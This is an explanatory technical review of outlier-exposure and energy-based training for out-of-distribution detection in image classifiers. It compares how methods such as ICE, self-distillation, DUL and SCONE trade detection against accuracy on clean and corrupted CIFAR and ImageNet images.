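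Research on continual learning, in which a network learns new classes in stages, gives some support to the idea that stored images help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) reports that training a network for OOD detection markedly improves detection but generally lowers classification accuracy. Accuracy improved only for a few methods that store earlier images and for one that changes the network's architecture.

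Slow damage over a long deployment is harder to rule out. Sekeh and Zhang describe a warehouse robot whose detector deteriorates over months although no single update looks wrong. They propose adding a learned correction to each update to account for future detection errors. They prove that this correction improves on ordinary training under several assumptions, including that the environment changes slowly, but they have not yet tested it on standard image benchmarks. AUTO's CIFAR streams contained 10,000 known images and at most 10,000 outliers, too few to show whether accuracy would hold after months of updates.

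## Outlier Exposure: fine-tuning on labelled images and collected outliers

AUTO keeps only one image per class to protect what the network has learned. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), uses all of the classifier's labelled training images, so any accuracy the network still loses can't be due to a shortage of old data.

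### Training and first results

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten epochs (passes through the labelled images), using the joint loss with an outlier weight of $\lambda = 0.5$. The learning rate started at 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate in the original training, so the network changed only gradually.

The outliers for CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Those for classifiers of larger images came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, with the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet set removed. The OOD test images came from other datasets, so the tests measured how well the training generalized to new kinds of outlier.

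Hendrycks and colleagues measured detection by the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. Averaged over several OOD sets, this share fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 62.7% to 38.5% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Near-OOD images remained difficult to detect. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set for the CIFAR-100 classifier, the share fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%.

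Both the variety and the number of outliers mattered. A CIFAR-10 classifier detected OOD images better after training on 30 classes from CIFAR-100 than on 10, but adding more classes barely helped. Using 50,000 of the varied web images worked almost as well as using many more. Images distorted with noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

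Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.73%, or 11 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. Because they chose $\lambda$ partly to protect accuracy, this small drop is little evidence of how much accuracy a higher $\lambda$ would lose. A network trained with outliers from the start did better on both tasks, with 95.74% accuracy and 6.15% of ID images flagged.

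### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues replaced the outlier loss with one that uses two energy margins. For an ID image $x$ and an outlier $x'$, it is

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \max\big(0,\; E(x) - m_{\text{in}}\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\; m_{\text{out}} - E(x')\big)^2,$$

and they added it to the classification loss with a weight of 0.1. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. An ID image therefore incurs no penalty once its energy is below −23, and an outlier incurs none once its energy is above −5. They also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies, but the energies themselves then failed to settle.

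The CIFAR-10 image and the house number that Liu and colleagues compared had energies of −11.19 and −7.11. If both were training images, their penalties would be 11.81² ≈ 139.5 and 2.11² ≈ 4.5. Most of the total penalty would come from the ID image, although the network already classifies it with near certainty.

| Dataset | Training | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original network (MSP) | 94.84% | 51.04% |
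| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 94.68% | 8.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | 95.13% | 3.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original network (MSP) | 75.96% | 80.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 75.70% | 58.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | 75.42% | 47.55% |

On CIFAR-100, each improvement in detection came with slightly lower accuracy. But Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. Their paper gives two error rates for energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, 4.87% in a table and 4.98% in the text. Both are lower than the original network's 5.16%.

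### Why neither loss requires wrong labels

Imagine a network flexible enough to choose its prediction for every image independently. Let $q_{\text{ID}}(x)$ and $q_{\text{out}}(x)$ be how often an image occurs among the labelled images and among the outliers, and let $P(k \mid x)$ be the probability that a labelled image with this appearance belongs to class $k$. The average loss that Outlier Exposure assigns to the image is then

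$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[q_{\text{ID}}(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\, q_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big]\log p_k(x).$$

This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to the terms in square brackets. The outliers add the same amount to every class, so the most likely class remains the most likely. Suppose a picture of a dog is equally common in both sets. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 70% for "dog" and 3.3% for each other class, which is less confident but still gives the right label.

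The energy loss is even easier to reconcile with correct labels, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore satisfy both margins without changing any probability.

Real networks have less freedom because they compute all their predictions from shared features. They also learn from a limited number of images, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. If accuracy falls even though all the in-distribution training images are labelled, the cause is these limits, not the training objective.

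### Accuracy in later experiments

Three later studies found that Outlier Exposure can reduce accuracy, and each proposed a remedy. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Cheon, 2020) and *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used WideResNets. *Three Factors to Improve Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, first posted in August 2023) used a ResNet-18, and its 2026 revision reports the largest accuracy losses of the three.

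| Study | Dataset | Original accuracy | Fine-tuned with outliers | Trained with outliers from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.84% | 94.73% | 95.74% |
| Lee and Cheon | CIFAR-10 | 95.12% | 94.74% | – |
| Wu, Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.11% | 95.23% | 94.88% |
| Choi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.69% | 93.12% | 90.12% |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 75.70% | – |
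| Lee and Cheon | CIFAR-100 | 76.63% | 75.58% | – |
| Wu, Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 76.01% | – | 75.82% |
| Choi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 75.70% | 73.86% | 66.47% |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. The 1.8-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because Choi and colleagues averaged eight runs with a standard deviation of 0.10 points.

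Using Outlier Exposure from the start of training raised accuracy by 0.9 points for Hendrycks and colleagues but lowered it by 3.6 points for Choi and colleagues on the same dataset. The two studies used different networks, training procedures and outlier sets, and Choi and colleagues usually used only 30,000 outliers. No experiment changes these settings one at a time, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

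The energy loss can reduce accuracy more when the network is trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, Choi and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 50%, while a weight of 0.01 gave 65.92%. The choice of margins may explain this. An untrained network with all 100 logits near zero has an energy of about −4.6. With $m_{\text{in}} = -27$, the value Liu and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, and a weight of 0.1, the weighted penalty on an ID image is about 50, while its classification loss is only 4.6. Training therefore pushes the network much harder to enlarge its logits than to learn the classes.

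### Recovering accuracy with soft labels

Lee and Cheon showed that a second round of training can recover the lost accuracy. They first fine-tuned a classifier with Outlier Exposure, using images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, as outliers. They then trained a new network, the student, on ID images only. Its training targets combined the correct label $y$ with the probabilities $p^{\text{OE}}$ that the first network, the teacher, gave to the same image:

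$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log p_y(x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} p^{\text{OE}}_k(x)\,\log p_k(x).$$

These targets are called soft labels because they spread some probability over the other classes. For a photograph of a dog, a soft label might give 90% to "dog", 7% to "cat" and the rest to other animals.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.63% to 75.58% with Outlier Exposure and rose to 76.80% in the student. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.12% to 94.74% and was 95.10% in the student. The student also learned to detect outliers from the teacher, although it had never trained on any. In one comparison, AUROC on house numbers was 94.19% for the teacher and 94.50% for the student, and AUROC on handwritten digits was 84.28% for the teacher and 90.95% for the student.

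The student had the same architecture as its teacher, so this kind of network did not have to lose the point of accuracy on CIFAR-100 to detect outliers better. However, some of the recovery may come simply from training on soft labels, which often improves accuracy by reducing overfitting. Lee and Cheon credit this effect. To measure it separately, one would have to compare this student's accuracy with that of a student trained on soft labels from the original network.

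Label smoothing, unlike some other soft labels, worsened detection at every strength that Lee and Cheon tried. It mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all classes, which trains the network towards flatter predictions on ID images. The outlier loss does the same on outliers, so the two kinds of image become harder to tell apart.

### Conflicting steps and mixed features

Wu, Jiang and colleagues identify three ways outlier training interferes with classification. They call the first contradictory gradients. In ordinary training, a step on an image raises only the logit of the correct class. The outlier loss has no correct class, so it raises the logit of every class with a probability below $1/K$. In energy fine-tuning, the ID term causes the problem because it lowers an image's energy by raising all its logits, including those of the wrong classes.

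Suppose an ID image has a probability of 0.35 for its correct class and 0.57 for a wrong one. A classification step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, raises the correct logit by 0.65 and lowers the wrong one by 0.57, so the correct logit gains 1.22 on the wrong one. If the image's energy is −11.19, the CIFAR-10 energy term raises each logit by 2.36 times its probability, which adds 0.83 to the correct logit and 1.35 to the wrong one. This reduces the relative gain to 0.70, so the network still learns the right class, but more slowly.

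The second problem, false likelihood, mainly affects detection. A class's logit grows as an image's features move away from the class boundary, even far past the features of that class's real images. A strange picture can therefore get a higher "dog" logit than a picture of a typical dog.

The third problem is that the features of ID images and outliers can mix. The outlier loss moves outliers towards the space between the classes, where predictions are flat. An outlier that starts on the far side of the "dog" cluster may have to pass through the cluster to get there. The final layer then has to give confident predictions for dogs and flat predictions for an outlier with nearly the same features. Wu, Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this crossing in a simulation with two classes and two features. In a plot of a real network's features after Outlier Exposure, outliers gathered in the centre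 and the compact ID clusters became long and thin.

Their method, ICE, replaces the final layer. Each class has a trainable centre $m_k$, and the score for a class depends on the distance between the image's features and that centre:

$$s_k(x) = -\big(h(x)-m_k\big)^{\!\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-m_k\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$, also trainable, determines how much a difference in each direction counts. The score is zero at the centre and negative everywhere else. Besides the usual classification loss, ICE uses a loss of $-s_y(x)$ to pull each ID image towards its own centre and the following loss to push outliers away from the nearest one:

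$$L_{\text{out}}(x') = -\log\Big(1 - e^{\max_k s_k(x')}\Big).$$

The outlier loss is 0.46 when the highest score is −1 and 0.05 when it is −3. Training therefore moves an outlier very little if it is already far from every class, and moves an outlier near a class outwards instead of through it.

On CIFAR-10, ICE raised accuracy from 95.11% to 96.02% with fine-tuning and to 96.38% with training from scratch. FPR95, averaged over five OOD sets, was 4.35% with fine-tuning and 3.33% with training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, training from scratch raised accuracy from 76.01% to 77.74%, but detection was slightly worse than with Outlier Exposure, with an FPR95 of 34.95% against 31.84%.

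An ablation on CIFAR-10 suggests that contradictory gradients matter most for accuracy. Training from the start with the energy loss gave 94.13% accuracy, and adding the new final layer gave 93.95%. The ordinary final layer with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, which lowers every logit on an outlier, gave 95.81%. Full ICE added 0.57 points to that. The ablation did not include the new layer without outliers, so some of ICE's gain over the original network may not come from the outliers.

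### Keeping the original network's predictions

Choi and colleagues argue instead that Outlier Exposure, which is meant to lower the network's outputs on outliers, also lowers them on ID images, so the network drifts away from its original predictions. They measured this on long-tailed CIFAR-10, which has many training images of some classes and few of others, using textures as the OOD set.

| Training | Mean negative energy, ID | Mean negative energy, OOD | AUROC |
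|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.71 | 6.05 | 65.74% |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.36 | 2.34 | 73.44% |
| Outlier Exposure with self-distillation | 6.23 | 2.45 | 79.40% |

Outlier Exposure reduced the gap between the two means from 2.66 to 1.02, yet AUROC improved. This can happen because AUROC depends on both the gap and how widely the scores spread around their means.

Self-distillation, the first of their three remedies, works against the drift. The developer makes two copies of the trained classifier and freezes one as the teacher. The other copy trains on labelled images and outliers as usual, with an extra penalty if its predictions differ from the teacher's. Before comparing them, the method softens both sets of predictions by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$:

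$$\tilde p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad L_{\text{KD}}(x) = -T^2 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde p^{\,\text{teacher}}_k(x)\,\log \tilde p^{\,\text{student}}_k(x).$$

For CIFAR, $T$ is 4. Logits of (9, 3, 2) then give probabilities of 72%, 16% and 12% instead of 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%, so the less likely classes count for more in the comparison. AUTO's consistency loss also uses a frozen copy, but only to restore the original top class on suspected outliers.

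Self-distillation preserves accuracy better than more training on the same labels, possibly because the teacher's predictions constrain the outputs for all classes, while an ordinary label identifies only the correct one. Choi and colleagues tested the effect at several values of the outlier weight $\lambda$.

| Method | $\lambda$ | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
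|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 0.5 | 93.12% | 95.41% | 73.86% | 81.96% |
| Outlier Exposure | 5 | 92.49% | 95.81% | 72.20% | 82.88% |
| With self-distillation | 0.5 | 93.73% | 94.28% | 75.55% | 80.16% |
| With self-distillation | 1 | 93.71% | 95.47% | 75.43% | 81.99% |
| With self-distillation | 5 | 93.39% | 96.47% | 74.20% | 84.56% |
| With self-distillation | 10 | 92.90% | 96.34% | 73.10% | 84.58% |

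With self-distillation and a weight of 1, detection was as good as with plain Outlier Exposure at a weight of 0.5. Accuracy matched the original network's on CIFAR-10 and was 0.3 points lower on CIFAR-100. Nearly all the accuracy loss from plain Outlier Exposure was therefore avoidable at that level of detection.

Accuracy still fell as detection improved. On CIFAR-100, raising the weight from 1 to 5 improved AUROC by 2.6 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points and barely improved detection.

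### Classes with few training images

Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 from 73.28% to 69.73%, about six times the drop on ordinary CIFAR-10. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the rare classes. For each class, they summed the negative energies of all test images that the network assigned to it. In the original network, the total for two common classes was 2.9 times the total for two rare ones. Outlier Exposure raised this ratio to 10.9, and self-distillation lowered it to 5.4.

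These totals shrink if the network assigns fewer images to a class or if its outputs on those images are smaller. Either change would be consistent with the network getting worse at recognising the rare classes. A likely cause is that these classes seldom appear in a training batch, so the classification loss rarely counteracts the effect of the outlier steps on them.

On the same data, accuracy depended heavily on the outlier loss. Energy fine-tuning gave 74.77% accuracy, higher than the original network, while OECC, a variant of Outlier Exposure with an added calibration penalty, gave 62.01%. Class imbalance therefore does not by itself force a loss of accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested another adjustment for imbalanced data, training the network to match the class frequencies on outliers instead of giving equal probabilities, but they found equal probabilities good enough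 for their own datasets.

### Why harder outliers help detection and hurt accuracy

Choi and colleagues' second remedy is to choose outliers by hardness, which they define as the outlier's MSP in the original network. A hard outlier is therefore one that the network confidently assigns to a known class.

Hard outliers are useful for detection because the detector currently accepts them. An easy outlier already scores below the threshold, so lowering its score further doesn't change whether it is rejected. But hard outliers also disturb the classifier more. With ten classes, the slope of the outlier loss with respect to the top logit is 0.05 for an outlier with an MSP of 0.15 and 0.85 for one with an MSP of 0.95, so the harder outlier pushes that logit down 17 times as strongly. The harder outlier probably also shares more features with real images of the class, so more of this reduction carries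 over to their logits.

Choi and colleagues sorted 300,000 outliers by hardness and fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers on groups of 30,000. Harder groups improved detection but lowered accuracy, until the hardest group sharply lowered both. Many of the pictures in that group looked like real CIFAR-10 images. Treating a picture of a dog as an outlier lowers the network's confidence on dogs, which also makes detection worse. In the earlier example of a picture equally common in both sets, the best prediction for "dog" is 70% with an outlier weight of 0.5, but only 25% with a weight of 5. The other classes then have 8.3% each, so a much smaller error can change the predicted class.

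They therefore chose what they call semi-hard outliers. The selection starts at the 75th percentile of hardness for CIFAR-10 and the 85th for CIFAR-100. For long-tailed CIFAR-100 it starts at the 90th, so the "semi-hard" outliers there are the hardest tenth.

Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that giving hard outliers more weight improved detection of the most difficult OOD images but slightly worsened detection of simple ones such as noise. A developer who expects both kinds would probably need some easy outliers too.

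### A contrastive loss and the combined results

The third remedy acts on the features. A contrastive loss draws images of the same class together and pushes all others apart. Choi and colleagues add a layer that turns each image's features into a vector $u_i$ of length 1. If $S_i$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same class as ID image $i$, the loss for that image is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i}\log\frac{e^{\,u_i \cdot u_j/0.1}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,u_i \cdot u_k/0.1}}.$$

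The sum in the denominator includes the outliers. Suppose a batch contains two dogs and a wolf, and the first dog's vector has a product of 0.9 with the second dog's and 0.8 with the wolf's. The loss for the first dog is 0.31. If training lowers the wolf's product to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02. The loss therefore separates the wolf from the dogs directly, without first requiring a flat prediction for it. The method puts several randomly altered copies of each image into the batch to give the loss more pairs.

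Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from grouping the known classes. On CIFAR-100, a standard contrastive loss that ignored the outliers raised accuracy from 73.86% to 75.00%. The full version gave 74.82%, with slightly better detection.

The results for all three remedies are averages over eight runs. FPR95 is also an average over six OOD sets, from which the benchmark's designers removed images closely related to the known classes. Each cell lists accuracy, then FPR95.

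| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 93.12% / 18.82% | 73.86% / 53.38% | 69.73% / 51.51% | 38.93% / 76.87% |
| With self-distillation | 93.39% / 15.43% | 74.20% / 48.49% | 74.79% / 41.02% | 39.59% / 74.08% |
| With semi-hard outliers | 92.90% / 18.04% | 73.62% / 49.98% | 71.35% / 47.29% | 37.77% / 74.51% |
| With the contrastive loss | 93.70% / 18.16% | 74.82% / 51.62% | 72.47% / 50.32% | 40.89% / 76.25% |
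| With all three | 93.38% / 13.81% | 73.13% / 43.16% | 77.67% / 37.19% | 39.73% / 67.95% |

The combination worked best on long-tailed CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy to 77.67%, 4.4 points above the original network, and gave the best detection. Some of this gain may not come from resolving a conflict with outlier detection, because self-distillation and contrastive training might also have improved a classifier that never trained on outliers.

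On CIFAR-100, the combination improved detection by ten points but lowered accuracy to 73.13%, which is 2.6 points below the original network and also lower than plain Outlier Exposure or either remedy on its own. The settings probably explain much of this loss. The combined method uses harder outliers and an outlier weight of 5, ten times the usual value, and Choi and colleagues chose the hardness level that gave the best detection. A developer who cares more about accuracy could use the contrastive loss alone, or self-distillation with a weight of 1, and accept weaker detection.

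Choi and colleagues also tested self-distillation and the contrastive loss on a long-tailed version of ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Accuracy was 39.20%, compared with 38.46% for plain fine-tuning, and FPR95 was 69.58%, compared with 73.45%. A network trained with outliers from the start was more accurate than either, at 40.17%, but its FPR95 was 73.42%. Training with outliers from the start therefore did not reduce accuracy heavily on this larger dataset, as it had on CIFAR.

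## Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10: accuracy lost on altered images of known classes

The accuracy figures for Outlier Exposure so far come from clean test images, which look like the training images. A deployed classifier also receives images of known classes altered by blur, snow and sensor noise. Training on outliers can reduce accuracy far more on these altered images than on clean ones, even when every update includes clean labelled images.

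### What a clean test set misses

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained six ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 from scratch, three with only labelled images and three with Outlier Exposure added at the usual weight of 0.5. The outliers came from TIN-597, a set of small ImageNet photographs.

Li and colleagues tested Outlier Exposure on three image sets. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and compression, to CIFAR-10's test images. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain other photographs of the same classes, though STL-10 shares only nine of the ten. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on these sets by "over 10%". Li and colleagues plot the results for each set but don't give the numbers. They also report that accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell significantly.

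Some of the loss may be specific to these test sets. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the outliers, so the network may have learned to give low confidence to anything that looks like an ImageNet photograph. That can't explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images all come from CIFAR-10.

Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the six OOD sets, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues suggest that digits differ too much from the photographs used as outliers. They found a similar limit when they added an "unknown" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

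Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) give exact figures for a similar comparison in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They fine-tuned a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with outliers from either TIN-597 or ImageNet-RC, a shrunken copy of ImageNet. They measured accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with random (Gaussian) noise. The figures are averages over five runs. DUL is their own method.

| Training | Outliers | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
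|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network (MSP) | None | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Outlier Exposure | ImageNet-RC | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Outlier Exposure | TIN-597 | 95.94% | 80.51% | 11.60% |
| Energy fine-tuning | ImageNet-RC | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| Energy fine-tuning | TIN-597 | 95.38% | 83.67% | 19.36% |
| DUL | ImageNet-RC | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |
| DUL | TIN-597 | 96.06% | 87.93% | 6.87% |

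With ImageNet-RC, Outlier Exposure caused 7 more mistakes on the 10,000 clean test images and 1,478 more on the noisy ones. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed almost all of these added mistakes.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the type of corruption. Over the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the average error rate rose from 23.64% to 32.42%. The error rate for glass blur nearly doubled, from 42% to 82%, while the rate for brightness hardly changed and the rate for contrast fell slightly. With TIN-597 as the outlier set, the error rate rose less for glass blur, but it rose from 19% to 41% for JPEG compression. This may be because the TIN-597 images contain compression artefacts, which the network learned to treat as a sign of an outlier.

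The effect almost disappeared in a larger experiment with 200 ImageNet classes, where Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images only from 74.84% to 74.75%. Detection also improved much less, with FPR95 falling from 58.23% to 53.62%.

### Why clean training images do not protect altered ones

A broad outlier set teaches the network to be unsure about many kinds of unfamiliar images, including some photographs of known classes. A photograph of a dog in heavy snow may share features with both clean photographs of dogs and outliers that have similar textures or faint outlines.

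Joint training restores the accuracy lost through outlier steps only for the kinds of image it includes. The training set contains clean images of dogs but none of dogs in snow, so for dogs in snow the update resembles training on outliers alone.

Lower confidence makes a correct prediction wrong only if another class overtakes the correct one. Before the update, the correct class often has only a small lead on altered images, and a single training step on an outlier can reverse it, as in the earlier three-class example.

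Measurements by Zhang, Feng and colleagues partly support this account. Energy fine-tuning with ImageNet-RC raised the average entropy of predictions on altered CIFAR-10 images from 0.11 to 1.05 (a completely flat prediction would have an entropy of 2.30). With TIN-597, entropy rose only to 0.14, but accuracy on noisy images still fell by 3.7 points. Flatter predictions are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of the lost accuracy.

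### The conflict between detection and generalisation

A detector that relies on class probabilities needs them to change when an image is unfamiliar. Generalisation, in the sense of labelling altered images correctly, needs them to stay stable. Zhang, Feng and colleagues express this conflict as a lower bound on the average classification loss for altered images:

$$L_{\text{altered}} \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{OOD}}\Big[\sqrt{L_{\text{out}}(x') - \log K}\Big] - 2d.$$

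The expectation is an average over OOD test images, and it is zero when the network gives all of them flat predictions. The number $d$ is the largest amount by which two networks of the given type can disagree more on altered images than on OOD images. If $d$ is small, the network's predictions can't differ much between the two groups.

The proof has three steps. A low outlier loss means that predictions on OOD images are nearly flat. If $d$ is small, predictions on altered images must be nearly flat too. A nearly flat prediction is far from a confident correct one, so the classification loss can't be very low.

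The bound applies to the loss, not the number of wrong labels. If each image has one clear label and the networks can give flat predictions, the constant in the proof is $C = 1 - 2/K$, or 0.8 with ten classes. The bound is therefore only 0.8 even when OOD predictions are flat and $d = 0$. A network with that loss can still label every image correctly, for example by giving 45% probability to the correct class and about 6% to each of the others.

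The bound is also uninformative unless $d$ is small. With ten classes, it becomes negative once $d$ exceeds 0.4, and a negative bound rules out nothing because the loss is never negative. Zhang, Feng and colleagues consider a small $d$ realistic because OOD images are so diverse that some closely resemble known classes. But a flexible network can probably tell most noisy images of dogs from images of house numbers, so $d$ could be close to its maximum of 1.

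Varying the outlier weight on CIFAR-10 gives the stronger evidence that better detection conflicts with accuracy on altered images. With Outlier Exposure, a weight of 0.0005 lowered FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36% but raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.55% to 13.58%. At the usual weight of 0.5, FPR95 was 5.60% and the error rate was 18.53%. A thousandth of the usual weight therefore gave most of the gain in detection. With energy fine-tuning, a very small weight lowered FPR95 from 20.57% to 14.69% without raising the error rate.

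These error rates are much lower than those implied by the main results, where Outlier Exposure at a weight of 0.5 mislabelled 27.43% of noisy images, although Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe the settings as the same. The sweep is therefore more reliable for comparing weights than for estimating the size of the loss.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

DUL, short for decoupled uncertainty learning, gives the detector something other than a flat prediction to look for. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and the class probabilities are

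$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j.$$

Only the ratios between these numbers affect the label, while their total works like an amount of evidence. Outputs of (90, 30, 30) and (3, 1, 1) both give probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, but the second represents much less evidence.

The numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. Nearly all of this distribution lies close to 60%, 20% and 20% when the numbers are (90, 30, 30), but it spreads widely when they are (3, 1, 1). Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this spread distributional uncertainty, and on CIFAR they measure it by the distribution's differential entropy, $h$. Overall uncertainty is the ordinary entropy of the class probabilities.

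DUL raises distributional uncertainty on outliers while keeping their class probabilities the same. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; h_0(x') + m - h(x')\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\big),$$

where $h_0$ and $p_0$ are the values before fine-tuning. The middle term penalises the network until $h$ has risen by a margin $m$. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises any change in the class probabilities. A wolf that the network called a dog with 90% probability can thus keep that prediction and still be easy to reject.

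The results support the claim that DUL preserves accuracy on altered images. After fine-tuning with either outlier set, accuracy on noisy images was slightly higher than the original network's. With ImageNet-RC as the outlier set, the average error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 23.71%, compared with 23.64% before fine-tuning.

The evidence that DUL also matches the best detectors is weaker. On CIFAR-10, it had the lowest FPR95 of the methods tested with TIN-597, but three other methods had a lower FPR95 with ImageNet-RC, including POEM at 3.32%. On CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC, FPR95 was 9.89% for POEM and 12.49% for DUL, but noisy accuracy was 42.18% with POEM and 56.27% with DUL. DUL therefore removed most of the trade-off, though some methods that lost noisy accuracy still detected outliers slightly better.

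Zhang, Feng and colleagues also added DUL's last term to older methods, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-RC. With this term, Outlier Exposure kept 87.41% accuracy on noisy images, but its FPR95 rose from 6.63% to 29.56%. Energy fine-tuning kept 87.45% with an FPR95 of 6.17%, although clean accuracy fell by about 0.9 points. The results probably differ because the added term prevents the flat predictions that Outlier Exposure trains the model to make on outliers, but still allows the energy to change. Much of the conflict therefore seems to come from using flat predictions to identify outliers.

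### SCONE: learning from altered images in deployment data

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, take a different approach and include altered images in the training data. Their method, SCONE, uses unlabelled wild data with three parts:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{ID}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{altered}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{OOD}}.$$

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, half of the wild images were of known classes with added noise, and a tenth were OOD. Outlier Exposure treats the whole mixture as outliers, which greatly lowers accuracy on the noisy images. With house numbers as the OOD images, that accuracy fell from 75.05% to 37.61%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.84% to 94.68%.

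SCONE extends WOODS, an earlier method for wild data. It pushes as many wild images as possible above an energy of zero, the boundary for rejection. At most about 5% of the labelled ID images may have an energy above a margin $\eta$, and the classification loss may at most double. With $\eta = 0$, the boundary can lie so close to the clean images that the classifier rejects the noisy ones. A negative $\eta$ forces the clean images well below the boundary, and noisy images with similar features tend to move with them.

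| Margin $\eta$ | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network (energy score) | 94.84% | 75.05% | 35.59% |
| 0 (WOODS) | 94.86% | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| −2 | 95.00% | 58.47% | 3.19% |
| −10 | 94.65% | 84.69% | 10.86% |
| −50 | 94.83% | 84.56% | 19.24% |

Accuracy on clean images varied by less than half a point, while accuracy on noisy images varied by 32 points. With a margin of −10, the network was better than the original at both classifying noisy images and detecting outliers, but its FPR95 was five times as high as with no margin.

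Bai and colleagues prove that a large enough margin protects altered images in a simplified setting. The classifier has two classes and fixed features, and it labels every ID image correctly with an energy below $\eta$. Each altered image lies within a distance $\delta$ of an ID image of the same class. The gap between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If

$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta,$$

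the classifier labels every altered image correctly and the detector accepts it. With $\eta = -10$, each ID image has a logit lead of more than 18.6, so the label survives any alteration that changes the lead by no more than that. However, doubling all the logits would double $L$ as well as the lead, without correcting a single label. The guarantee therefore helps only if training increases the lead more than it increases $L$.

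A developer can choose $\eta$ without labelling any wild images by checking what share of a held-out mixture the detector rejects. When Bai and colleagues did this, the detector rejected 58.49% without a margin and 55.54% at $\eta = -2$, which suggests that it was rejecting most of the noisy images. At $\eta = -10$ it rejected 17.30%, much closer to the true OOD share of 10%, so they chose that margin.

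SCONE's protection depends on having altered images in the wild data. When there were none, noisy accuracy was 76.52% with the margin and 76.44% without it. The main tests used the same type of corruption in the wild data and the test images, so they do not measure how well SCONE handles types of corruption absent from the wild data. On 100 ImageNet classes, the margin raised noisy accuracy from 44.46% to 65.34%, but FPR95 rose from 10.50% to 27.13%.

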